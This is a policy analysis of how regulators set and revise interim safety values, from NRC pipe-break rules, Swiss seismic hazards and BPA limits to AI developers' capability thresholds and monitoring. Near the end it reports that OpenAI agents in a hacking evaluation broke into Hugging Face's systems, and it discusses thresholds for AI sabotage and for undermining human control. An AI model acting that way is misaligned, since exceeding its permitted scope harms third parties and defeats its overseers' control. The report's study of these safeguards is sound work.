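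In August 2007 the commissioners approved the staff's approach to the committee's concerns and cut the permitted increase in risk from "small" to "very small". The 2009 text reflected both decisions. The NRC would have to approve owners' methods for analysing the larger breaks, whereas the 2005 proposal had relied on inspections. Equipment that a plant counted on for those breaks had to be able to run on electricity generated at the site, and plants needed better ways of finding leaks. Each plant also had to show that the general studies of pipe breaks and earthquakes applied to it, and could not then make changes that would invalidate that finding.

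These additions made the rule safer but less attractive to owners. The NRC removed one major burden by limiting the required risk assessments to changes that the new rule made possible. Even so, in its paperwork estimate, the agency assumed only six respondents a year, each spending almost 8,900 hours on reports and records. It also asked the public whether it should allow any net increase in risk.

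### Why the rule was never issued

The rule had so many changes that the NRC published all of it again for comment in August 2009. The staff sent the commissioners a final version in December 2010. Three months later, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. An NRC task force set up after the accident recommended a clearer framework for balancing defence in depth against calculations of risk, the issue that had divided the staff and the committee in 2006. The staff asked to withdraw the rule to consider the recommendation first, and the commissioners agreed in 2012. The NRC formally discontinued the rulemaking in 2016, as part of a wider effort to reduce its workload.

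Objections to the reopening clause did not stop the rule. The backfit exemption stayed in every published version, despite the industry's opposition. The delay over defence in depth probably did more damage, because the rule was still unfinished when Fukushima made it difficult to defend relaxing any emergency cooling requirements. By then, few owners seemed eager to use the rule, so the NRC had little reason to take it up again.

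The staff later revived the transition break size for fuel with higher enrichment, and it is now an option in the NRC's July 2026 licensing proposal. The old question matters again because plants that redesign their systems around a smaller break will need to know what they must do if break frequencies rise.

### A duty to review in trade law

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has an agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, which are rules that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and contaminated food. Governments must normally base these measures on an assessment of the risk, so that they cannot use health as an excuse to keep out foreign goods. Article 5.7 of the agreement makes an exception for cases where the evidence is too thin for a proper assessment. It sets four conditions:

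1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases its measure on the pertinent information that is available.
3. It seeks the additional information necessary for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure accordingly "within a reasonable period of time".

The first two conditions apply when a government chooses an interim measure, and the others impose a continuing duty on it. A binding treaty imposes that duty, whereas the NRC described its own duty only in an explanatory text.

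The WTO's Appellate Body applied these conditions in 1999, in *Japan – Measures Affecting Agricultural Products*. To keep out the codling moth, a fruit pest, Japan banned several kinds of fruit from countries that had the moth. It would lift the ban if the exporting country showed that a treatment such as fumigation killed the insect. But Japan required separate tests for each variety, so American growers who had proved that a treatment worked on one variety of apple had to prove it again for the next. The United States argued that repeating the tests had no scientific basis.

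Japan relied partly on Article 5.7. The Appellate Body held that a government must meet all four of the article's conditions, and it upheld a finding that Japan had failed the last two, which were to seek the missing information and to review the measure within a reasonable time. Japan had gathered some information, but not the kind that would show whether variety made a difference to the treatment. It had also taken too long over its review, although the agreement had been in force only since January 1995. The Appellate Body did not set a general time limit. It held that a reasonable time depends on the circumstances, including how hard the missing information is to obtain, and that in this case obtaining it would have been relatively easy.

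The WTO's Article 5.7 stops a cautious measure from lasting indefinitely without evidence. The NRC's commissioners had the opposite worry, and the agency's clause was meant to stop a relaxation from outlasting the evidence for it. The WTO's duty is also easier to enforce, because an exporting country that is losing sales has good reason to complain, and a government that loses the case can no longer use Article 5.7 to defend its measure. Anyone can petition the NRC to change a rule, as the industry's trade body did in 2002, but the drafts contained no binding date or duty to re-estimate break frequencies that a petitioner could have held the agency to.

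"Reasonable" is as vague as "significantly", and the Appellate Body's ruling on what it meant for Japan's fruit tests came nearly two years after the American complaint. A fixed date would have been quicker to apply. For a reopening clause, the more useful part of the decision is the requirement that new information bear on the question the interim measure left open. A regulator that promised to re-estimate how often large pipes break could not meet that requirement by listing more small leaks, unless it also showed what those leaks implied about large breaks.

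## What happened when awaited results arrived

The NRC never issued its pipe-break rule, so the rule's reopening clause was never tested. Other authorities have gone through the whole sequence, from provisional decision to reassessment. Swiss and American regulators made nuclear plants recalculate their earthquake hazards. The European Union's food safety agency set a temporary limit for a chemical while it waited for an animal study. The governments that settled with Exxon over an oil spill kept the right to ask for more money if unexpected damage appeared. They made a claim and dropped it nine years later.

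### Swiss earthquakes: an interim hazard in two months

A plant's *seismic hazard* is a set of curves showing how often shaking of a given strength is expected at its site. Swiss operators must show that, in a 10,000-year earthquake, the reactor would stay cool and nobody outside the plant would receive a radiation dose above 100 millisieverts. Shaking at that level has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded in any year. Engineers often summarise the shaking as *peak ground acceleration*, measured in g, the acceleration due to gravity.

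In 1999 the Swiss nuclear regulator, now called ENSI, told plant operators to recalculate the earthquake hazard at all four sites with the best methods available. The operators commissioned PEGASOS, an expert elicitation that ran from 2001 to 2004 and followed the strictest version of an American procedure for earthquake studies. According to ENSI's *Neubestimmung der Erdbebengefährdung an den Kernkraftwerkstandorten in der Schweiz* (2016), the regulator largely approved of the study but thought more work could narrow its wide uncertainty. In 2008 the operators began the PEGASOS Refinement Project, with new earthquake records and new boreholes at every site. They expected it to take less than four years.

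The Fukushima accident happened during that work. Three weeks later, on 1 April 2011, ENSI ordered every plant to prove again that it could withstand the 10,000-year earthquake. The plants had to use the refinement project's data as they stood, so swissnuclear, the operators' association, had two months to derive an interim hazard estimate from the unfinished study.

*Intermediate Seismic Hazard (May 2011)* (Renault and Roth, 2011) describes the shortcuts this took. Four groups of experts had been modelling where earthquakes start and how large they can be. One group had not finished, so the analysts left it out and gave the other three equal weight. Eight of the project's nine models of how shaking weakens with distance still needed correcting for Swiss rock, so the analysts used only the ninth, in a version they described as a conservative best estimate. They also set no upper limit on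 how strong the shaking could be, which made the results slightly more cautious and cut the computing time to about a quarter. The calculation stopped at the bedrock, so each plant had to work out how much the soil above would amplify the shaking.

Renault and Roth warned that the final results of the refinement project (PRP) would differ, but said that the interim hazard "should not underestimate the future PRP results". The Swiss analysts were deliberately trying to produce a number that the final results would not exceed, whereas the NRC's interim pipe-break estimates had been cautious largely by accident.

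The plants finished their proofs on time in March 2012, and all passed. Gösgen had chosen the 2004 PEGASOS results over the interim hazard because they were higher.

Experts working for Austria's environment agency had complained that the Mühleberg plant, near Bern, was relying on a long-outdated peak ground acceleration of 0.15 g. ENSI (2012) replied that Mühleberg's latest safety proof had used 0.24 g. ENSI expected the refinement project to finish by the end of that year. It would then review the results and set a new seismic hazard level, and Mühleberg would have to prove its safety again against that level.

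Under this commitment, Mühleberg would have to repeat the proof even if the hazard went down. A 2009 ordinance supported this by requiring operators to redo their safety analyses and reassess the plant's risk whenever the hazard assumptions change. Under the rules in force in 2011, a plant that could not show that it met the dose limits had to shut down for the time being.

### The study ENSI rejected

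The project delivered its final report in December 2013, a year later than ENSI had expected. Its hazard estimates were mostly lower than those from 2004, and less uncertain. ENSI's reviewers had attended every workshop and written 396 comments. In April 2015 they accepted the project's models of how shaking travels and how the soil at each site amplifies it. But ENSI (2015) judged the part on earthquake sources "deficient and not acceptable", so it also rejected the hazard results.

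The trouble came from a new catalogue of past earthquakes. Records of old earthquakes use several magnitude scales, and the Swiss Seismological Service had changed the way it converted them to a common one. The project's planners had expected the change to make little difference, but it had a large effect on estimates of how often earthquakes happen and how strong they can get. ENSI concluded that nobody recognised this until the interviews with the source experts were over, so the experts had no chance to reconsider their answers.

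Abrahamson and Coppersmith (2015), who had led the technical work, rejected all of this in *Position on the ENSI late stage review observations of the PRP*. They listed the meetings at which the experts had discussed the catalogue. The experts learned of the conversion problem in April 2009, debated it at workshops until February 2010, and received further calculations until August 2011. Abrahamson and Coppersmith also accused ENSI's reviewers of relying on the original 1997 guidance for such studies instead of the 2012 update. In their view, the reviewers were only supposed to check whether the experts had justified their technical choices, and went beyond that role by proposing their own.

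They also argued that the supposed flaws could hardly matter, because the Seismological Service had just finished its own national model, independently of the project, and it gave similar results for the four sites.

The list of meetings is detailed and hard to dismiss, although the people who compiled it were defending their own project. ENSI had also questioned the source experts directly in spring 2015 and was left with the same reservations. The practical argument is weaker than it looks, because the two complete models gave similar results partly through differences that cancelled out. ENSI commissioned a calculation that combined the Seismological Service's earthquake sources with the parts of the project it had accepted, and the results were generally higher than those of either complete model. The Service's sources must therefore imply stronger shaking than the project's, and the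 rest of the Service's model must imply weaker shaking, or the two totals would not have been so close.

ENSI adopted the combined model partly because its higher results erred on the side of safety, which means it chose the model after seeing the results. The choice is easy to defend, since both parts of the model came from reputable sources, but no panel of experts had endorsed the combination. ENSI's 2012 commitment did not cover what would happen if the study failed its review. The interim hazard stayed in force, and ENSI (2015) still treated it as the recognised hazard for the Beznau plant in June 2015. The new hazard took effect on 26 May 2016, 29 months after the final report.

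### From 0.24 g to 0.36 g at Mühleberg

For Mühleberg, the interim hazard had not been cautious enough.

| Basis for Mühleberg | Peak ground acceleration |
|---|---|
| Older value, criticised in 2012 | 0.15 g |
| Interim hazard, used in the March 2012 proof | 0.24 g |
| Hazard set in May 2016, at the reactor building's foundations | 0.36 g |

ENSI quoted the 0.24 g without saying whether it applied at the surface or at the foundations, so the increase may not be exactly 50 per cent. It was still clearly an increase, because ENSI also compared the two hazards at foundation level and found the new one higher at Mühleberg. The two were close at Beznau and Leibstadt. At Gösgen, the 2004 figures the plant had used were high enough to cover the new hazard.

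The dispute over earthquake sources accounts for only part of the increase. ENSI (2021) put the new hazard at Mühleberg on average 12.6 per cent above the refinement project's result. Without that difference, the 0.36 g would be about 0.32 g. This estimate is rough because the 12.6 per cent is an average over many frequencies of shaking, but it suggests that the operators' own study would also have exceeded the interim value.

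A higher hazard matters because of the way plants prove their strength. For each component, engineers estimate the acceleration at which it has an even chance of failing. They then reduce that figure to allow for random variation (βR) and for gaps in their own knowledge (βU):

proven strength = median strength × e^(−1.65 × (βR + βU))

A component has about a 1 per cent chance of failing at its proven strength. Suppose a pump has a median strength of 0.8 g, with uncertainties of 0.25 and 0.30. Its proven strength is then 0.32 g, so it easily meets a requirement of 0.24 g but does not meet one of 0.36 g.

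ENSI's *Verfügung* (2016), the formal order to Beznau, set three main deadlines. The plant had to update its post-Fukushima proof by 21 December 2018 and its risk model by 28 June 2019, and submit a more detailed analysis, also covering the 1,000-year earthquake, by 30 September 2020. The operators had asked for more time. ENSI (2016) records their complaint that the required method was exceptionally demanding by international standards.

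The order also required plants to use the new hazard in their everyday engineering and permit applications as soon as ENSI had checked the necessary building calculations. Until then, they had to make suitable allowance for any effects they could foresee. Most reopening clauses lack this interim requirement, which stops a plant from designing new equipment to a number already known to be too low.

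Mühleberg's owner submitted its updated proof in November 2018, while the reactor was still running. ENSI asked for more information and completed its assessment in January 2021, more than a year after the plant shut down and too late to affect its operation.

ENSI approved the first stage for all the plants in 2021 and the second in 2022. By April 2024 it had also approved the last stage for every plant except Gösgen, according to ENSI's *Leibstadt and Beznau nuclear power plants can withstand infrequent severe earthquakes* (2024). It asked for some improvements but found nothing that called the overall results into question. Replacing the interim hazard took five years, and finishing most of the checks that followed took almost thirteen. No plant failed, so the threat of a shutdown has not been tested.

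### American earthquakes: new hazards, old design limits

American plants also had to recalculate their hazards after Fukushima, but they started from a *design earthquake* fixed when each plant received its licence, usually in the 1960s or 1970s. These served as interim values during the recalculation, although nobody had chosen them for that purpose. In August 2011 a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in Virginia shook the North Anna plant harder than its design earthquake at some frequencies. The plant shut down safely, and the NRC let it restart that November after inspections.

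On 12 March 2012 the NRC wrote to every operating plant, under a power that obliges licence holders to reply, and asked them to recalculate their earthquake hazards with current data and methods. Plants in the central and eastern states could use a new model of earthquake sources, which experts had built under a less elaborate version of the procedure used in Switzerland. Those plants reported in March 2014, and the few in the west reported a year later.

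The NRC then compared each site's new *response spectrum* with the plant's design spectrum. A response spectrum shows how strongly an earthquake would shake objects with different natural frequencies. Large structures and heavy equipment mostly respond between 1 and 10 cycles a second. If the new spectrum stayed below the design spectrum in that range, the plant did not need a full risk study, which examines how an earthquake might lead to core damage. If it was higher in that range, the plant could need one. If it was higher only at frequencies above that range, the owner had to check sensitive parts such as electrical relays.

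This trigger was usable because it specified the quantity, the range and the direction before the results arrived, and anyone with the two curves could apply it. But it had no margin, so an excess of 1 per cent counted the same as an excess of 100 per cent. The NRC used its judgement to sort the plants that exceeded the threshold, and eventually required detailed risk studies at about twenty sites.

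The agency also did not wait for those studies, some of which took until 2019. Plants whose new hazard was higher had to explain why they could keep running in the meantime. Most also did a quicker check that one set of cooling equipment could survive shaking up to twice that of the design earthquake.

In its 2012 letter, the NRC requested information but did not change the design earthquake. It would decide afterwards whether to require anything, and for most improvements it would have to satisfy the backfit rule. The staff had hoped to go further through a separate regulation on severe accidents, which would have required plants to protect their portable emergency equipment against the recalculated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners removed that requirement by three votes to two. The majority preferred to deal with each plant individually under the existing rules. The two dissenters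 objected that a plant whose recalculated hazard was higher than it was built for would have no general duty to protect the equipment against it.

The majority's case was reasonable. Plants are usually much stronger than their design earthquake implies, as North Anna had shown, and the risk studies examined that strength directly. But the American arrangement guaranteed a new calculation and let the agency decide what to do about the result, whereas a Swiss plant had to meet the dose limits under the new hazard. American owners made some changes voluntarily.

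The NRC has since tried to avoid relying on accidents to prompt a reassessment. In 2017 the commissioners approved a standing process in which staff continually collect new information on earthquakes, floods and other natural hazards, judge whether it matters for safety, and pass anything significant to the agency's normal procedures. An obvious candidate for review appeared in 2018, when the Pacific Earthquake Engineering Research Center published NGA-East, a new set of models of how shaking travels through the hard rock of central and eastern North America. Plants there had based their 2014 calculations on an older set. The process makes staff responsible for looking at such models but leaves them to judge what counts as significant, much as the pipe-break drafts did.

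### Bisphenol A: a limit 20,000 times lower

Manufacturers have long used bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard clear plastics and the linings of food cans, and small amounts get into food. In January 2015 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, cut BPA's *tolerable daily intake*, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. EFSA lowered it from 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 4 and called the new limit temporary.

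EFSA started from kidney changes in mice, which it converted to a human dose of 609 micrograms per kilogram a day. It divided that by 25, the usual allowance for differences between species and between people. Some studies also hinted at effects on the immune system, the brain and breast tissue, among others, but EFSA thought the evidence too uncertain to set a limit by. It allowed for these effects by dividing by a further 6:

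609 ÷ (25 × 6) = 4 micrograms per kilogram a day

The extra factor of 6 made this a conservative interim value, with the added caution stated openly.

EFSA was waiting for CLARITY-BPA, a long rat study by US government scientists. The scientists gave groups of rats daily doses of BPA between 2.5 and 25,000 micrograms per kilogram, some for two years, and published the main results in 2018. The US Food and Drug Administration considered the results reassuring. University researchers who had examined animals from the same experiment disagreed, and several reported effects at the lowest dose.

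EFSA had undertaken to review the evidence as a whole. If it had promised to reassess only when this study showed harm, people could have argued indefinitely about whether it had. In 2017, before the results came out, EFSA published a protocol that set out which studies it would consider and how it would judge them. The review covered more than 800 studies. The decisive one was a 2016 mouse experiment, unrelated to the study EFSA had been waiting for, in which BPA increased the proportion of a type of immune cell involved in inflammation.

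From those mice, EFSA derived a human dose of 8.2 nanograms per kilogram a day. A nanogram is a thousandth of a microgram. The usual factor of 25 became 50, because EFSA's experts put the chance that some other effect occurred at an even lower dose at 57 to 73 per cent:

8.2 ÷ 50 ≈ 0.2 nanograms per kilogram a day

EFSA published this limit in April 2023. It was 20,000 times lower than the temporary one, and dietary exposure among Europeans of all ages exceeded it by a factor of a hundred or more. The lowest dose in the awaited rat study was 12,500 times the new limit, so the study could not have tested that limit directly.

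Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and the European Medicines Agency objected that nobody had shown that the change in immune cells leads to disease in mice or people. EU law requires agencies that disagree on a scientific matter to resolve the disagreement or publish an account of it, and EFSA and the two agencies published theirs alongside the new limit. The German institute then calculated its own limit of 200 nanograms per kilogram a day, a thousand times higher than EFSA's.

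The objection is serious, because a limit based on an early biological change can be far too strict if the change turns out to be harmless. EFSA answered that a disturbance of the immune system at such low doses was a warning it could not ignore. But even the German limit, the more lenient of the two, is 20 times lower than the temporary limit, so both sides agreed that the temporary limit had been too high. EFSA had divided by 6 to allow for uncertain effects, and it would have needed to divide by about 120 to reach the German limit.

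EFSA can only advise, so the European Commission and the member states had to decide how to act. In December 2024 they adopted a ban on BPA in materials that touch food, with a few exceptions. It gave manufacturers eighteen months to comply in most cases and three years in others. EFSA took just over eight years to replace its temporary limit, and the ban came almost ten years after EFSA first called that limit temporary.

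### Exxon Valdez: a claim that nobody had to decide

The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska's Prince William Sound in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. In 1991 Exxon settled the civil claims of the US and Alaskan governments for $900 million, payable over ten years. No one could yet know how much lasting damage the oil had done, so the sum was in effect an interim estimate. The settlement allowed the governments to claim up to $100 million more, subject to several conditions:

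- A population, habitat or species had suffered a substantial loss or decline because of the spill.
- The governments could not reasonably have known of the injury or anticipated it in 1991.
- The money would pay for restoration, at a cost not grossly disproportionate to the benefits.
- The governments made the claim between September 2002 and September 2006.

The settlement paid for a great deal of research, but it did not name a study that would decide the matter. The most important finding was that some of the oil lasted longer than the few years most scientists had expected. In 2001 a team led by Jeffrey Short, a government chemist, dug about 9,000 pits in the Sound's beaches. They found oil at more than half of the places they sampled, some of it only slightly weathered. Other researchers linked the remaining oil to the slow recovery of sea otters and harlequin ducks, which dig for food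 in the same beaches and shallows.

On 31 August 2006, the day before the period for claims ended, the governments demanded $92 million to find the remaining oil and speed up its decay. Exxon refused to pay, disputing that the claim met the conditions. The governments could have asked the court to enforce the claim, but they commissioned more research on where the oil was and whether treatment would work, and regularly told the judge that the work was continuing. They withdrew the demand in October 2015, explaining that sea otters and harlequin ducks had recovered and that the evidence no longer supported a claim under the settlement.

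That decision is defensible. The clause was meant to pay for restoration, and it would be hard to justify spending money to restore a population that had already recovered. Digging up beaches might also have done more harm than leaving the oil in place. But the animals recovered while the claim was pending, so the delay helped remove the grounds for it. The settlement gave the governments four years to make a claim but set no deadline for resolving it, so Exxon lost nothing by waiting.

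The requirement that the injury be unforeseeable also penalised people for thinking ahead. In 1991 a careful scientist would have listed every kind of lasting harm that the oil might cause. The longer the list, the easier it would later be for Exxon to say that the governments had anticipated the problem.

### Who had to act, and by when

| | Swiss earthquakes | US earthquakes | Bisphenol A | Exxon Valdez |
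|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim value | 0.24 g at Mühleberg | Each plant's existing design earthquake | 4 micrograms per kg a day | $900 million |
| Awaited study | PEGASOS Refinement Project | New hazard calculation for each site | Two-year rat study | None named |
| Result | 0.36 g, after ENSI replaced one part | Higher than the design earthquake at many sites | 0.2 nanograms per kg a day, from a wider review | Oil persisted, with harm to some species |
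| Consequence | All plants had to prove their safety again | Detailed risk studies at some twenty sites | EU ban in materials that touch food | $92 million claim, later withdrawn |
| Elapsed time | 5 years to the new hazard | 2 to 3 years to the new hazards | 8 years to the new limit | 15 years to the claim, 24 to its withdrawal |

The Swiss and European reassessments did not require anyone to show first that something had gone wrong. ENSI was going to set a new hazard whatever the refinement project found, and EFSA was going to review its limit even if the rats were healthy. The American letter also required every plant to do the calculation. By contrast, Exxon owed the Alaskan governments nothing until they had shown damage, proved that the spill had caused it and argued that they could not have foreseen it.

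Reviewing everything takes a lot of work. The operators of Beznau and Leibstadt spent years on new proofs although the plants' hazard had barely changed from the interim value. A numerical trigger would have spared them much of that work and still flagged Mühleberg. A trigger may therefore be best used to decide how much work must follow a new result, as in the American comparison of spectra, while the review itself goes ahead in every case.

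The burden of delay also fell on different parties in each case. Swiss operators had to deliver their proofs by fixed dates and risked a shutdown if they could not show that their plants were safe. In Alaska, the burden fell on the governments, which had to go to court against a company with good reason to resist. In the United States, owners had to produce the new hazard estimates, but the NRC then had to justify any change it wanted. This process led to many calculations but few orders.

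Four cases are too few to prove that these differences were decisive. The two earthquake programmes followed the Fukushima accident, and BPA had attracted public concern for years, whereas the Exxon spill was seventeen years old by 2006. The Exxon clause was also a bargain between opponents, while the others were instructions from a public authority. Public pressure may explain why the reassessments began, but it explains less well why the Swiss one was still on schedule in 2020, nine years after Fukushima, when the operators submitted the last of the analyses ENSI had ordered.

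## How AI evaluation thresholds are set and revised today

AI developers wrote most of the thresholds in force at the end of 2026. Laws in the European Union, California and New York set a few numerical thresholds, but these mainly determine which developers must have a safety policy. Developers still choose which capabilities count as dangerous, how to test for them and what to do when a model has them.

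### What the companies count as dangerous

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sets four thresholds in its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. It crosses the second if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth covers AI that can automate research, though for now it applies only to AI research.

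OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a High model, and a Critical model also requires them during development. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research. It also has some lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe.

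Nearly all of these thresholds are verbal descriptions that someone has to interpret. Those for AI research come closest to a number. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, if automation is a plausible cause. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). OpenAI's Critical level requires a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". If automation tripled a company's rate of progress, the company would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, unless its model also met OpenAI's alternative test of being a superhuman research scientist.

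Anthropic has already had to revise this definition twice. In July 2026 it decided that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company wants to detect runaway acceleration, so the choice makes sense. But AI could then take over much of the research without crossing this part of the threshold, as long as something else was slowing progress down.

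### Who can move a threshold

| | Who changes the policy | What prompts a change | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose, and the board approves | Nothing specific | None |
| OpenAI | A group of senior staff recommends, the leadership decides and a board committee oversees | "Significant new information" | "Periodically" |
| Google | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" | Reasonable grounds to think that the policy, or the company's adherence to it, has been materially undermined | At least once a year |

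Anthropic's board must also consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors. The company has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect and log the changes. Every three to six months it must publish a risk report that discusses whether its models have crossed any thresholds, but nothing requires it to reassess the thresholds themselves regularly.

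The three companies do update their policies. Google published four versions in under two years, and Anthropic published nine in under three, five of them between February and July 2026. But none of the three has specified a result that would require it to make a threshold stricter.

Google comes nearest with its *alert thresholds*, which it sets slightly below the critical levels so that staff have time to prepare. When a model reaches one, Google must assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. If staff judge that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. A threshold that triggers too early does need adjusting, but Google makes this judgement after seeing the result, and it would have to pay for the safeguards. The policy also sets no limit on how often Google can change the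 threshold.

### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

Failed tests are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails all of 30 independent attempts at a hacking task, the 3/N rule, used earlier for pipes that had never broken, rules out only success rates above about 10 per cent. Even at a success rate of 1 per cent, an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To be confident that an attacker's chance over a hundred tries was below 5 per cent, testers would need to see about 6,000 failures in a row. They would also have to assume that the attacker was no better than they were at getting results from the model.

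Developers have responded with *precautionary classification*, which means treating a model as having a dangerous capability if they cannot rule it out. This is the nearest thing in AI to a conservative interim value. Google wrote the same idea into one of its tracked levels, which a model reaches when Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control.

Anthropic made the best-known decision of this kind on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards it calls ASL-3, which include programs that screen conversations for help with weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required a positive argument that a model was far enough below each threshold. The company could not make that argument for Opus 4 on biological weapons. In one trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire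 such weapons scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic said it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, and called its decision precautionary and provisional.

Anthropic also said that it would keep studying the model and might remove or adjust the safeguards if the threshold turned out not to have been reached. The decision included no date for finishing that study and no test that would settle the question. The only revision Anthropic mentioned was loosening the safeguards, which makes sense because Opus 4 already had the stricter ones. The NRC's clause, by contrast, was meant to tighten the rule. Anthropic released more capable models within months, which made the question about Opus 4 much less important.

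In July 2025, OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. It treated the product as High for biological and chemical risks, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High for cyberattacks, again as a precaution.

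In another case, Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating the work of junior AI researchers, but acknowledged that ruling out this capability was getting harder and took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to report on the risk that it might pursue goals of its own, and on how the company had reduced that risk. Anthropic had already promised such reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6, so the doubtful classification mattered less. This approach works well when the safeguard is a report, but few companies would voluntarily halt development because of a similar doubt.

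"Cannot rule out" also leaves the probability unspecified. One company might use the phrase when it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and another might use it at 5 per cent. An interim value set at the 95th percentile at least shows how cautious it was meant to be. None of the companies has published an equivalent figure for these decisions, though they could ask specialists to estimate one.

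### GPT-6 Astra: from doubt to a finding in 25 days

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach that level. A model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help or, given only a general goal, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish. The company based its decision on several days of tests and the opinions of experts. It promised to continue testing and to work with government agencies and outside safety organisations, but did not set a date for a conclusion or specify a test that would decide it.

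OpenAI responded immediately to the provisional finding by pausing work on Astra that did not meet tighter security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company also began using software tools to monitor all internal use of Astra. It had previously required this only for evaluations and certain kinds of training. Staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. The monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of that used by the work it monitored. The paused work and extra computing gave the company a strong incentive to settle whether the provisional finding was correct.

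It did so on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so staff built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

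Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built one attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

The evidence for dangerous ability is strong, but the definition refers to "many" systems, and OpenAI described detailed results for only a few and never said how many would be enough. The vagueness did no harm this time because the company chose the stricter classification. Another developer with the same results could say that two systems are not "many" and change nothing. OpenAI also built one of its main tests after the first announcement. That was sensible because the existing test was unreliable, but if the new test had cleared the model, outsiders would have had to trust OpenAI's choice of test.

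The required response was also unclear. For a Critical model, the *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, but smaller-scale training continued. If the duty to halt began only with the finding of 1 September, OpenAI had by then decided that its safeguards were sufficient. If the duty began on 7 August, OpenAI complied only if its new controls already met a Critical standard, which the framework did not contain. A precautionary classification needs to specify which duties start while the doubt remains.

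OpenAI released the model on 3 September with restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). Outsiders had two days before the release to examine the finding and the company's case for its safeguards. The study was much quicker than the NRC's five years because testers could experiment directly on what worried them.

A separate event did more to prompt a general reassessment. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not classified any earlier model as Critical, the level at which the framework requires safeguards throughout development. The agents therefore caused real damage while below that level. OpenAI said the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack, so the failure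 may have been more in where it applied safeguards than in how it measured capability.

OpenAI then announced that it would revise the framework but gave no date, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training run of this kind. The company was still working on a framework that would require this. By 18 November, it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release, and was holding back a successor called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). An accident had prompted a reassessment that no clause required, as the Fukushima accident did for earthquake hazards.

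### How Anthropic's commitments changed

Anthropic's policy is the easiest to follow because the company keeps a log of changes. The first version, in September 2023, included a threshold for models that could survive and copy themselves without human help. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted to have some threshold while it developed a better understanding of the threat, which closely fits the idea of an interim value. In October 2024, it decided that the abilities it had originally described did not justify ASL-3 safeguards. It turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", at which staff would test further and speed up their preparations. No planned study had produced results by then, and the company based the decision on its own analysis.

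The same revision relaxed two requirements that Anthropic had failed to meet. Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and the revision extended the interval to six months. Anthropic had also promised a safety margin large enough for its tests to give a warning before a model trained with six times as much *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) could reach a threshold. Some of its tests were not designed to establish that margin, and the new policy removed the sixfold figure. Anthropic argued that frequent deadlines led to rushed tests and that the science could not support a precise margin.

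The argument about deadlines is persuasive, because a better test is more useful even if it is slightly late. The argument about the margin is weaker. Uncertain science is a reason to keep a margin, and even a rough factor of six protected against some error. Anthropic could have kept that factor, or chosen a larger one, until forecasting improved.

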